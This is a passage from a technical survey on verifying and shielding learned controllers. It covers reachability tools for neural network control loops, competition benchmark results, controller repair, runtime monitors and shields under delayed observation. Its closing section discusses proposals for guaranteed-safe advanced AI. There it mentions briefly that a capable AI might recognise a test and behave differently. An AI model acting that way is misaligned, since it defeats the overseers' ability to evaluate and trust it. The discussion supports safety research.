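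The method allows agents to rely on each other's promises in a circle. This is sound because a program checks the whole set of promises together, verifying that they all hold at the start and that, whenever they all hold, every permitted combination of actions preserves them for another step. The program searches for sets of promises and keeps those that pass. In the largest cases, it examined up to 12,001 sets and certified up to 390. During training, a selection rule tries different certified sets and favours those that have recently earned more reward, switching only between runs.

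Adalat and colleagues tested this on six tasks, including a line of cars. In three of the tasks, no set of independent shields could enforce the requirement. Where independent shields existed, the promises increased the reward and brought it close to that of a central controller. The best safe strategy is available only if some certified set permits it, and there is no proof that the selection rule will find that set.

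### Learning a plan and checking it afterwards

Computing a shield means solving a game that covers every possible strategy. It can be much easier to learn one strategy and check only the states it can reach. *Correctness-Guaranteed Strategy Synthesis and Compression for Multi-Agent Autonomous Systems* (Gu, Jensen and colleagues, 2024) presents MoCReL, a method that does this with an extended version of Stratego. The example is a Volvo Construction Equipment quarry, where autonomous wheel loaders and trucks must move a given amount of stone and task times can vary.

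MoCReL first learns a table of scores for states and actions. It then runs an exhaustive query such as `A<> goal under policy` to check that the plan always reaches the goal, however long each task takes within its limits. A shield only keeps the system safe and doesn't guarantee that it reaches the goal. If the check fails because the table doesn't cover some state, more training runs may help. If it fails because the plan contains a wrong action, the user should examine the model or the reward.

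During the check, MoCReL marks the table entries the plan uses, and afterwards it deletes the rest. In one case this reduced the table from 103 MB to 0.05 MB. Plans cannot depend on clocks, so the chosen action stays the same throughout a zone and Uppaal's usual search still works. Plans can still meet deadlines, but only if their decisions don't require knowing the exact time.

The experiments had two to six agents, whereas the group's earlier, purely exhaustive method handled at most four, and only with fixed task times. Of the 21 cases listed individually, 17 produced a plan that passed. Learning was much harder when task times were uncertain. One case with three agents and uncertain times took 100,000 training runs and almost five hours, while a larger case with fixed times took 5,000 runs and half an hour.

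One of the failures shows why the exhaustive check matters. After only 100 to 500 training runs, the statistical engine estimated the plan's probability of success at above 97%. It gave the same result in all ten repetitions, probably because no simulated run failed. But even after 100,000 training runs, the exhaustive check found a way for the plan to fail. Gu and colleagues suspect that random simulation rarely reaches the goal in such large models, so the learner gains little from extra runs. They suggest using the counterexamples to guide further training.

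## Checking a neural network controller in closed loop

MoCReL could check its learned plans exhaustively because each plan was a finite table. A neural network computes its action from real numbers, so it usually has no such table. If a trained network has to run without a shield, a safety proof must cover the network and the plant together. Bounding the network's output is not enough, because the safety of an action such as hard braking depends on the car's position and speed.

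### One control period at a time

Reachability tools for plants can be extended to this case. Most networks work by *sample-and-hold*: the network reads the state at the start of each control period, and its output stays constant until the next one. The tool then repeats four steps:

1. Enclose all states the plant can be in at the start of the period.
2. Compute bounds on the network's outputs for every state in that enclosure.
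3. Propagate the states through the plant's equations for one period, allowing every output within the bounds, and compare all states along the way with the unsafe set.
4. Take the enclosure at the end of the period as the start of the next one.

Step 2 is new. Finding the exact range of a network's outputs is hard in general because the underlying decision problem is NP-complete, so tools usually compute an over-approximation. Step 3 adds its own over-approximation, and step 4 feeds the combined error back into the network.

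### A tank with one neuron

A small example shows how the errors build up. Water flows into a tank and raises its level x by 1 m/s. The controller is a single *ReLU* neuron, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Every 0.5 s it sets the outflow to u = max(0, x − 1), so the next level is

$$x^+ = x + 0.5\,(1-u).$$

At levels of 1 m or more, this is 0.5x + 1, which halves the distance to 2 m in every period. The level must stay between 0 and 4 m, and it starts between 1.5 and 2.5 m. The simplest tool would store separate intervals for x and u:

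| Time | True levels | Levels according to intervals | Outflow according to intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.50 to 2.50 m | 1.50 to 2.50 m | 0.50 to 1.50 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 1.75 to 2.25 m | 1.25 to 2.75 m | 0.25 to 1.75 m/s |
| 1 s | 1.88 to 2.13 m | 0.88 to 3.13 m | 0 to 2.13 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 1.94 to 2.06 m | 0.31 to 3.63 m | 0 to 2.63 m/s |
| 2 s | 1.97 to 2.03 m | −0.50 to 4.13 m | |

After 2 s the intervals include both an empty tank and an overflow, although the real level has almost settled at 2 m. The tool combines the lowest level with the largest outflow, which the network only chooses at the highest level. This widens the range of levels, which widens the range of outflows in the next period. From 1 s onwards the intervals also include levels below 1 m, where the neuron would be off.

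Tracking how u depends on x fixes this. Between 1.5 and 2.5 m the neuron is always on, so u = x − 1 exactly. A tool that stores this equation gets the true levels in every row.

An error remains only if the neuron is on for some states and off for others. Suppose the level starts between 0.5 and 2.5 m, so that the neuron's input z = x − 1 lies between −0.5 and 1.5. A straight line cannot describe the neuron over this range, but a band between two parallel lines can contain it:

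$$0.75z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; 0.75z + 0.375.$$

With this band, the computed range for the next level is 1 to 2.44 m, while the true range is 1 to 2.25 m. One period later, the neuron is on over the whole range, and the computed upper limit is 2.22 m, compared with a true limit of 2.13 m. The error has halved because this plant halves every deviation. Separate intervals would already include an empty tank by then.

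An unstable plant, such as an inverted pendulum, magnifies the error. For inputs between −a and b, the band that bounds a neuron's output has height ab/(a + b), so a wider set of states also makes this bound less precise.

Splitting the starting set at 1 m would remove the error, because the neuron is either always off or always on in each part. But n undecided neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, so tools usually split the set of states into a moderate number of boxes and accept some error in each.

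### How the tools bound the network

The main tools differ in what they remember about the relation between state and output.

**JuliaReach** passes a zonotope through the network layer by layer. For each undecided ReLU neuron, it uses a band like the one above and adds the band's height to the zonotope as a new generator. It handles the plant's equations with Taylor models.

**NNV** uses *star sets*. Like a zonotope, a star has a centre and a list of vectors, but any linear inequalities can constrain the coefficients. A star can therefore describe an undecided neuron by a triangle instead of a band, which would give the tank's exact range of 1 to 2.25 m. NNV can also split the star at each undecided neuron to compute the network's exact output set.

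**CORA** uses *polynomial zonotopes*, which also allow products and powers of the coefficients. These sets can be curved, so they can follow a smooth activation function more closely than straight bands do. CORA can also automatically refine its description of individual neurons.

**POLAR** represents the network's output as a Taylor model, a polynomial in the state plus an error interval. It can pass the polynomial directly to the plant's equations, which preserves the relation between state and action from one period to the next.

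**Verisig** originally turned the network into a hybrid automaton. This works for the S-shaped sigmoid function σ because y(t) = σ(zt) satisfies

$$y' = z\,y\,(1-y), \qquad y(0) = \tfrac12,$$

and reaches σ(z) at t = 1. A tool such as Flow\* can then treat network and plant in the same way. Verisig 2.0 computes Taylor models for the network instead. ReLU neurons have no such differential equation.

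Two newer tools build on CROWN, a method that bounds each neuron by two linear functions and traces these bounds back from the output to the input. CROWN-Reach uses these bounds for the network and Flow\* for the plant. immrax computes its enclosures by following a single trajectory of a larger system that has the enclosures' bounds as variables.

### What the tools solved in 2025 and 2026

ARCH-COMP has a separate category for these systems. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on neural network control (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 benchmarks and the results of four tools on the same server. The table leaves out immrax, which solved a slightly different problem, and an aircraft benchmark with discrete time steps. "Unsafe" means the tool found a violation.

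| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Cart with rotating weight, sigmoid network | 4 | 3 × 20 | 4.7 s | 7.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU network | 4 | 3 layers | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | Not given | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s |
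| Double pendulum, "less robust" network | 4 | Not given | Open | 67 s | 825 s |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" network | 4 | Not given | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Airplane | 12 | Not given | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Open |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 412 s | 135 s | Open |
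| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Not given | Smaller start set only | Open | No result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | Open | No result | Open |

(The "more robust" pendulum network fails partly because it has to meet a tighter limit than the other one.)

These networks are very small, each with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The unicycle's network has about 3,500 weights and biases and the quadrotor's about 9,300, whereas large language models have billions. Tools that analyse a network without a plant can handle larger networks.

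Size alone doesn't explain which benchmarks remain open. The cart-pole network acts every 0.02 s for 10 s, so the tool has to analyse 500 control steps. CORA succeeded only after the starting range of each variable was cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach needed a starting range 100 times narrower in each of six variables. The docking problem has a simple plant, but its requirement compares the spacecraft's speed with its distance from the target, and both are nonlinear functions of the state variables. Simulations look safe, but the reachable set that CORA computes grows uncontrollably.

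CROWN-Reach took almost an hour for the quadrotor because it divided the starting set into 1,024 parts.

The two navigation networks have the same structure and differ only in their training. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning, which updates the network using single states, while the robust one was trained on whole sets of states, which favours networks that react similarly to similar inputs. CORA verified the robust network about 180 times as fast as the standard one, and JuliaReach and immrax could verify only the robust one. Choosing a training method with verification in mind can therefore make the proof much easier.

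#### What a verdict covers

For a network that acts continuously instead of by sample-and-hold, the verdict may change. The tool immrax supports only continuous feedback. Under this assumption it verified cruise control in 0.12 s, but the single pendulum's network failed, and a simulation confirmed the violation. All the other tools that tried this benchmark verified it with a control period of 0.05 s. A proof for one way of connecting the controller doesn't carry over to the other. (For attitude control, the 2026 results table lists a violation for immrax, while the text describes a successful proof.)

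The aircraft benchmark, VerticalCAS, is a collision-avoidance system with nine networks of five layers and 20 neurons each. The networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may respond with any of several accelerations. No tool covered all of these choices. Each assumed that the pilot always picks the middle value or always picks the "worst" one, which brings the aircraft closest together. The system is safe for two of four initial climb rates with the middle value, and for only one with the worst. The violations are real counterexamples to the full requirement, but the safe results do not prove it, because the pilot could also switch between accelerations.

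The verdicts also depend on the programs being correct. CROWN-Reach uses Flow\* for the plant, and JuliaReach uses its own Taylor-model solver. Qian and Platzer found small errors in both programs' enclosures, so agreement with CORA, which uses different methods, is useful extra evidence.

#### Changes since 2025

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 benchmarks and hardware. The tools that returned in 2026 solved essentially the same instances. The main change was that JuliaReach became faster. For example, its time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

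NNV took part only in 2025. It verified cruise control in 27 s, the cart with the rotating weight in 25 to 118 s depending on the network, and the robust navigation network in 405 s. It also returned verdicts for the aircraft benchmark, the airplane and the single pendulum, and left the rest undecided. For the pendulum, it had to divide the starting set into 1,400 parts and took 99 s, so describing a network exactly does not by itself make the closed loop easy to verify. Verisig and POLAR took part in neither year.

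### Proofs without a time limit

Most of these benchmarks cover 1 to 40 seconds. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) avoids the time limit by dividing the proof into two parts. The first part uses differential dynamic logic to show that a *control envelope* is safe. The envelope is a formula that states which actions are allowed in each state, like a shield written as an inequality. The second part shows that the network always chooses an allowed action.

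Suppose a car follows another that drives at constant speed. The gap between them is p metres, it shrinks at w metres per second, and the follower can brake at 5 m/s². Braking prevents a collision if

$$p \ge \frac{w^2}{10}.$$

If the follower chooses an acceleration a for 0.1 s and the gap is still shrinking afterwards, this condition has to hold again for the new gap and the new speed:

$$p - 0.1w - 0.005a \;\ge\; \frac{(w+0.1a)^2}{10}.$$

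At a closing speed of 10 m/s, braking takes 10 m and coasting for one period uses another metre. The envelope therefore forbids coasting at gaps below 11 m. Full braking satisfies the second inequality whenever the first holds, so a safe car always has an allowed action.

The logical proof shows that any controller that obeys the envelope is safe forever. It is then enough to analyze the network alone and check whether its output violates the envelope in any safe state. This check does not propagate sets of states around the loop, so errors cannot build up from period to period. However, the check involves products of variables, which many network verifiers cannot handle. NCubeV, a verifier developed by Teuber and colleagues, can handle them for ReLU networks.

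Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that the method needs an envelope as its starting point. For a car, this is a formula for the braking distance. For a less familiar plant, finding one can be as hard as finding the invariant for any other deductive proof.

Another way to prove properties over unbounded time is to train a certificate together with the controller. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, train one network as the controller and another as a *Lyapunov function*, which is positive everywhere except at the target state and decreases along every trajectory. The existence of such a function proves that the system approaches the target. An SMT solver checks the conditions on a bounded region. Very close to the target, the function and its rate of change are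 both nearly zero, and the solver's interval arithmetic is too coarse to determine their signs. The researchers therefore exclude a small ball around the target from the solver's check and analyse it with a linear approximation.

In their method, the plant's equations also come from data. The user supplies a list of possible terms, such as x² or sin x, and the program computes the coefficients from measurements. If the list omits a term that the plant's true equations contain, the proof applies to a model that differs from the real plant.

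### What Uppaal can do with a network

Uppaal can simulate a network that is compiled into a library. According to UPPAAL's *External Functions*, a model can import functions from such a library in Uppaal 5.0 and later, with official support only on Linux. For the bouncing ball, the declaration could look like this:

```
import "/home/user/lib/libplayer.so" {
  int choose(double p, double v);
}
```

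The player calls `choose` every 0.1 s and hits the ball if the result is 1. The query `Pr[<=120;10000](<> Ball.Stop)` estimates the probability that this network loses the ball. `choose` must not store anything between calls. Otherwise one simulated run could influence the next, and the confidence interval, which assumes independent runs, would be wrong.

The exhaustive engine cannot analyze such a network. It works with zones, each containing infinitely many clock values, while a compiled function takes one value at a time and gives no bounds for the values in between. According to Uppaal's documentation, symbolic queries also don't support floating-point expressions such as this function's inputs.

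If the network takes only a few whole numbers as input, its decisions fit into a table that can become part of the model. The exhaustive engine can then check the table like any other discrete variable.

### When verification fails

A failed proof may mean that the controller is unsafe or that the enclosure is too wide. CORA therefore starts by simulating random runs. If a run violates the requirement, CORA recomputes it with rigorous bounds, because the simulation may contain rounding errors. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of search for violations *falsification*.

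If no violation turns up, smaller starting sets and tighter bounds on the network are worth trying before changing the controller. The controller has to change if a violation is real or the proof still fails.

Replacing only the last action before the violation often doesn't prevent it. A car that is about to hit an obstacle may already be going too fast to stop because of a mistake made several control periods earlier. Retraining on the failed cases can correct early mistakes too, but it changes the whole network and may introduce new failures. Repeated rounds of retraining and verification are also not guaranteed to end.

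#### Local repairs with ReachECO

Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, uses the failed reachability computation to find which decisions to change. It requires a controller that chooses the same action everywhere within a cell, which is a box of the state space. The researchers use *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, which are trained like neural networks but run as circuits of small lookup tables. Step 2 of the loop becomes trivial because the tool splits the reachable set along the cell borders and looks up one action for each piece.

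ReachECO then works as follows:

1. It computes the reachable boxes forwards until one fails. A box fails if its current action could lead to an unsafe state during the period, or to a state that is already known to be lost.
2. It looks for another action that keeps this box safe for one period. If there is none, it goes back to the box from which the failing one came and looks for an action there that allows two safe periods, and so on.
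3. It records all the safe continuations it finds. Different failures may call for different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver searches for one action per cell that satisfies all of them, preferably close to the original.
4. It changes the affected cells and resumes the forward computation at the earliest period that the change could influence.

Any controller that ReachECO returns has passed the forward computation, so ReachECO's soundness theorem guarantees that no run from the starting set becomes unsafe within the chosen number of periods. If all boxes reachable in one period lie within those of the previous period, the guarantee holds for all time. The theorem assumes that the enclosures of the plant's behaviour are correct. In the experiments, each plant had its own enclosure formulas.

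ReachECO provably terminates if the numbers of cells, actions and periods are finite and the constraint solver always finds a solution when one exists, though the result may be "unknown". If the search tries every action, ReachECO finds a repair whenever the enclosures are tight enough to prove that some controller on these cells is safe. Trying every action is often too slow, so the experiments used a short list of candidates.

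#### Cruise control

Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers to follow a car that drives at constant speed. The starting set covered about 96% of the states in which the gap is less than 100 and shrinking, but braking can still prevent a collision. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for all time. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

| Method | Lost states known in advance | Proved safe | Time | Behaviour changed |
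|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8% |
| Retraining on failed cases | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 97% |
| Retraining a ReLU network, checked with NCubeV | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 48% |
| Adding a patch to a ReLU network (REASSURE) | Yes | No | 88 s | 1% |
| ReachECO, trying only full braking | No | Yes | 19 s | 13% |
| Further training with STLGym | No | No | 47 s | 41% |

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the ReLU networks are different controllers. The one that REASSURE patched was already safer, which partly explains why so little of it changed. NCubeV doesn't support the patched network's architecture, so it could not check that network. STLGym rewards the controller during training for meeting the requirement, but none of the controllers it produced was safe in every test run.

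A record of which states are lost makes the search much shorter. With gaps below 30, ReachECO took 163 s on average if it never recorded lost states, 29 s if it recorded them along the way, and 3 s if it had a full list of them from the start.

#### Docking and driving

*Docking2D* is based on the spacecraft benchmark that no competition tool solved. Kresse and colleagues used a larger starting set and followed the spacecraft until it docked, for more than 850 periods instead of 40. They proved all three of their controllers safe, in 15 to 65 minutes. One needed no changes, and another needed changes in 5 cells. The third was safe in only 76% of test runs from the starting set and needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

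The competition's own network remains unverified. One of the new controllers passed without any repair, so much of the progress evidently comes from using a controller that is easy to enclose. The new controllers do not seem to perform worse, as their rewards are close to that of the competition's network.

In *Car2D*, a car has to pass two obstacles. The original controller was safe in 1,000 test runs, but the reachable set touched an obstacle after three periods. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 s, and the proof then succeeded. The test runs rarely visited some of these cells. The changes there may prevent rare accidents or only remove false alarms caused by the enclosure. The proof is valid in either case, but it does not show that the original controller was dangerous.

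#### Repair or shield

Kresse and colleagues compare a repaired controller to a shield that is built into the controller and active in only a few places. A shield protects any controller, but computing it requires solving a game over the whole grid. ReachECO has to examine only the cells that the controller can reach, and the docking controller's grid has more than 330 million cells in total.

The repair is valid only for this controller and this starting set. The proof no longer applies if the controller is trained further or if a disturbance outside the model pushes the plant out of the reachable set.

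A repair can also be much smaller than one that corrects every cell from which one action could lead into the unsafe set. For the third docking controller, the patch takes about 6,400 lookup tables, while the researchers estimate that correcting all those cells would take at least 120,000. No separate program has to check the controller's actions while it runs.

So far, ReachECO has worked only on plants with few variables. If a mistake happens many periods before the accident, the search must consider long sequences of actions. With 11 candidate actions, this was already too slow for the larger cruise-control problem unless the lost states were known. In such cases, a user could first compute some of the lost states on a coarse grid and give them to ReachECO, as long as the computation never marks a safe state as lost.

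## Running a verified or shielded controller on a real system

Every proof and estimate so far concerns a model. Mitsch and Platzer (2014) point out in *ModelPlex* that any model deviates from the real world, and that the proved properties are guaranteed to hold only while the real system fits the model.

A small deviation from the model's assumptions can cause a collision. The control envelope for the car assumed braking of 5 m/s², so it allowed a gap of 10 m at a closing speed of 10 m/s. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s², stopping takes 12.5 m. The car hits the one in front at 4.5 m/s, even though its controller obeyed the envelope throughout.

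One remedy is to include the wet road in the model. A proof for all braking decelerations of 4 m/s² or more covers both roads, but the controller must then allow for a 25% longer braking distance. Disturbances can be modelled in the same way, as a range from which the environment picks the worst value. But widening a range gives the environment more ways to win. The juggler, for example, had no winning strategy once the mosquito could return after 1 second.

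Ranges also don't help with effects that nobody thought of. The ball model omits air resistance, which decelerates a real tennis ball moving at 10 m/s by roughly 2 m/s², a fifth of gravitational acceleration. Widening only the range of β would still leave the wrong equations for the flight.

### Monitors derived from the proof

A *runtime monitor* is a small program that compares the running system with the model. ModelPlex, a method built into KeYmaera X, derives such monitors from the same hybrid program as the safety proof. Let α be one round of the control loop, meaning one decision followed by one period of physics. The proof shows that S holds after any number of rounds from a starting state that satisfies A:

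$$A \rightarrow [\alpha^*]\,S.$$

After each round, the monitor checks whether some run of α leads from the previous state x to the new state x⁺. If every check has passed, the observed states form a run of α\*, so S holds in each of them.

In differential dynamic logic, this check is a formula about α, which still contains differential equations. ModelPlex turns it into plain arithmetic and proves that the result is correct. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), give the example of a car that either accelerates at a fixed rate A or coasts. With t ≥ 0 as the time since the last decision, its monitor is

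$$\big(a^+ = A \,\wedge\, v^+ = v + At \,\wedge\, p^+ = p + vt + \tfrac12 At^2\big) \;\vee\; \big(a^+ = 0 \,\wedge\, v^+ = v \,\wedge\, p^+ = p + vt\big).$$

This is a *model monitor*, which checks the physics after the car has moved. A *controller monitor* checks only the controller's decision, before the car carries it out. Here it requires that a⁺ is A or 0 and that the controller does not change p or v.

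Engineers have long used a similar arrangement called Simplex, in which a monitor switches from an untrusted controller to a trusted one. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex monitors, unlike Simplex monitors, come with a proof and also check whether the plant fits the model.

#### What a monitor can miss

Measured values never satisfy an equation exactly, so a practical monitor needs a tolerance. The safety proof then has to cover a plant that deviates by the full tolerance in every round. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose state is only partly observable.

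The tolerance also limits what the monitor can detect. Without air resistance, a ball falling at 10 m/s should reach 10.98 m/s after 0.1 s, but a tennis ball reaches only about 10.8 m/s. A sensor accurate to 0.05 m/s reveals this difference in a single period, while one accurate to 0.2 m/s may not.

A bigger problem is that the alarm can come too late. On the wet road, the car's monitor raises the alarm 0.1 s after braking begins, because the speed has dropped by 0.4 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s. The alarm is correct, but the collision is already unavoidable. The monitor could not have detected the weak braking earlier, because it affects the car's speed only once the car brakes.

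Designers can gain time to respond to an alarm by proving safety for a wider range of conditions than the monitor accepts. If the proof covers braking down to 4 m/s² and the monitor raises an alarm below 4.5 m/s², the car can still stop safely after most alarms. This margin helps when brakes wear gradually, but not when ice suddenly reduces braking to 1 m/s², because the proof no longer applies and the alarm comes too late.

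#### What to do after an alarm

Fulton and Platzer use both monitors during training, in a method called *justified speculative control*. In each round, the program uses the model monitor to check whether the last transition fits the model. If so, the learner may choose only actions that pass the controller monitor, as it would under a pre-shield. If not, the learner may choose any action. Fulton and Platzer prove that both the training and the finished controller are safe as long as every transition fits the model.

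Fulton and Platzer lift all restrictions at the moment of greatest danger because observation has just shown the model to be wrong, so its list of safe actions no longer guarantees anything. They also convert the monitor's yes-or-no output into a number and use it as a reward, which teaches the learner to return to states that the model describes. In simulations of a simple cruise control, this reduced the number of unsafe states, though they call their experiments preliminary.

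For most machines, a fixed fallback such as braking or switching off seems the better choice. It has no guarantee outside the model either, but engineers can test it in advance, whereas a learner may not have enough time to learn.

### A state known only through sensors

The shields described so far require exact knowledge of the state. If a sensor can be wrong by up to e, the shield must allow only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the reading.

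In the hand-computed tank, the safe action changes at a level of 2.5, so if a reading of 2.5 may be off by any amount, the controller can't be sure that either action is safe. If the pump moves the level by at most 1.4 per step instead of 1.5, both actions are safe near 2.5, and the controller can tolerate an error of up to 0.1. Tolerance to sensor error therefore comes from states where the shield allows more than one action, so a shield that is only just possible has no tolerance.

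The game has to include the sensor error, as PHAVer's model of the oil pump did with 0.06 litres. Intersecting the permitted actions of all the cells around a reading is not enough. An action chosen this way is safe now, but the cells around the next reading may have no permitted action in common.

A learned perception system makes this much harder, because nobody has a guaranteed bound on its error. Engineers can measure the error on test images, but then the safety result is a statistical estimate that holds only for similar images. Some mistakes also can't be described as a range of error. If a network overlooks a pedestrian, there is no estimated position to put an interval around.

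*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop on robots and formal methods, describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes or cables using sonar, without GPS and in unknown currents. The team verified parts of the closed loop and the neural networks that interpret the sonar images, and computed reachable sets online to account for the uncertain environment. They also needed runtime monitors and a structured written argument to connect these partial results.

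### Shields for late information

Information can also be accurate but out of date. Suppose the player sees the ball falling at 3.5 m/s, but the reading is 0.1 s old. The ball is now falling at almost 4.5 m/s, and at that speed the hit has no effect.

When observations arrive late, the controller of a deterministic plant can work out the present state from the last observed state and the actions it has sent since. This is harder when the environment may also have acted in the meantime. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) compute shields that are safe for everything the environment could have done during the delay.

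#### Construction

The starting point is an ordinary discrete-step game. With a delay of δ steps, the shield has access to the state from δ steps ago and the δ actions sent since then. Its decision must depend on all of these, so a table with one entry per state is no longer enough.

A direct translation into a game without delay would store every possible sequence of pending actions, and the game would grow exponentially with δ. Cano Córdoba and colleagues instead use an algorithm that increases the delay gradually:

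1. Solve the game without delay and remove the states from which the controller loses.
2. Solve the remaining game with a delay of one step, and again remove the losing states.
3. Increase the delay by one and repeat until it reaches δ.

Removing states early is sound because a controller that loses with recent information also loses with older information. The worst case is still exponential, but the game usually shrinks each round.

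If the learned controller proposes an unsafe action, the shield must choose a replacement without knowing the current state. It considers all the states the system could be in now and picks the safe action with the best average score over them. The score can be the longest delay at which a state can still be kept safe, or the number of steps from the state to the nearest unsafe one. The step count takes much less computation and led to almost as few interventions.

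#### Driving experiments

The researchers tested the shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, after modifying its standard automatic driver to be more reckless. In one scenario, two cars approach a crossing. The game records each car's distance from the crossing in steps of 2 m and its speed in steps of 1 m/s, which gives about 1.15 million states. In each 0.5 s time step, each car can accelerate, brake or coast.

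In the other scenario, a pedestrian can move 1 m in any direction per step. With a delay of three steps, she may be up to 3 m from her last observed position, so the shield brakes earlier. At the crossing, the shields with longer delays also switched on and off several times in the same run, because they braked for a worst case that didn't happen.

| Delay | Synthesis, two cars | Synthesis, pedestrian |
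|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 13 s | 9 s |
| 1 s | 48 s | 34 s |
| 1.5 s | 167 s | 119 s |

Each further step of delay multiplies the time by about 3.5. At that rate, handling a delay of six steps would take about two hours for the cars. A controller that acts every 0.1 s would reach six steps with a delay of only 0.6 s.

The shields prevented collisions in every car scenario the researchers tried. They tried only several scenarios, all in a simulator, so the main evidence for safety is the proof based on the game. The game conservatively overestimates acceleration and underestimates braking, but its definition of a collision is narrow. As printed, it counts a collision only if both cars are exactly equally far from the crossing at the end of a step, although a car has length and can travel 10 m in one step. Unless the implementation is stricter, the proof does not rule out collisions that happen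 between steps or between cars at slightly different distances from the crossing.

The guarantee also depends on the assumed maximum delay. If the network drops a message and the next one arrives after 2 s, a shield designed for delays of up to 1.5 s no longer protects the car. A simple timer can detect the excess delay and trigger a fallback.

### Rounding and simulation errors

A shield computed from simulations inherits the simulator's errors, which can all make the system look safer than it is. Euler's method, the simplest integration method, moves a bouncing ball for a short time h at its current speed and then updates the speed. Each step adds 9.81²·h²/2 to the ball's energy per kilogram. With h = 0.01 s, a flight of 2 s adds almost 1 J/kg, enough to lift the ball by 10 cm. The simulated ball is therefore easier to keep bouncing than a real one.

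A modeller can find such errors by plotting a quantity that should stay constant, here the energy in free flight. Smaller steps or a better method reduce the error. Rigorous enclosures bound it but take much longer to compute.

Rounding also affects the finished controller. The proofs of a monitor or shield use real numbers, but a processor rounds after every operation, so a test such as p ≥ w²/10 can come out wrong close to the limit. To address this, a program called VeriPhy turns a verified model into an executable that uses interval arithmetic, computing a lower and an upper bound for each value. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes how a second theorem prover, Isabelle/HOL, checks the computation of these bounds. The executable occasionally raises a false alarm when the interval contains the limit.

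### States without an allowed action

On a real system, a sound shield can run out of allowed actions for any of the reasons above, although in theory this never happens if the system starts in a safe state. In CARLA, rounding positions and speeds to the grid occasionally led the pedestrian game into states with no allowed action. No violation followed, but the proof does not cover what happens after such a state.

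In Uppaal, a deadlock ends the run, and Fulton and Platzer's learning process also stops if no action is left. A real car keeps moving, so engineers should choose in advance what the software does when the list of allowed actions is empty. Full braking is a natural choice for a car. The player should probably hit the ball whenever a hit has an effect. A learned controller's choice is unreliable in such states, because training under the shield never reached them.

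If the shield is sound and the system started in a safe state, an empty set of allowed actions proves that some assumption has failed. For a shield based on samples, the cause may also be a transition that the simulations missed. Each case is worth recording with the last few measurements to help with diagnosis.

### Tests on physical hardware

The workshop report describes a robot arm for grasping space debris. Its developers wrote down 20 requirements, such as choosing a suitable grasping point and avoiding collisions. They proved some properties in advance and checked others with runtime monitors, first in simulation and then on a physical testbed. The monitors detected faults the team had deliberately inserted. The testbed also revealed hardware limits that interfered with some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

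A second team worked on a drone for inspecting underground mines, where it can lose its signal and has no GPS. They focused on one fallback, in which the drone retraces its path and lands. They tested it in the laboratory and in a mine simulator, and combined the results with an analysis of what could go wrong.

Such tests can reveal a gap between the model and the machine, but they can hardly show that failures are rare. By the bound for clean runs, it takes about 5,300 runs without a failure to show with 99% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails. If each run lasts two minutes, that is 177 hours on the real machine, and the runs have to start again after any change to the controller.

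### Could the same approach make advanced AI safe?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose basing the safety of advanced AI on three components. A *world model* describes how the AI system's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. These correspond to Uppaal's model, query and engine.

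One argument for the proposal is that a very capable system may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas a proof doesn't rely on observed behaviour. The world model doesn't have to be exact, because it can contain ranges and probabilities, and the guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm. People also don't have to trust the AI that writes a plan or a proof if a small, separate program can check it. The model doesn't have to cover the whole world either. For example, an AI system that balances a power grid can be limited to sending commands to the grid, and engineers already have good models of power grids. Monitors of the kind described above could then detect when the grid no longer fits those models.

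Andrew Dickson argues against this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world is only as good as the approximation behind it. The threats that worry people most, such as engineered pathogens, depend on biology and human behaviour, which no existing model predicts in enough detail. Even perfect equations would need initial conditions that nobody can measure. A proof about a machine's design also doesn't show that the physical machine matches the design or that nobody has tampered with it, so somebody has to inspect the machine repeatedly.

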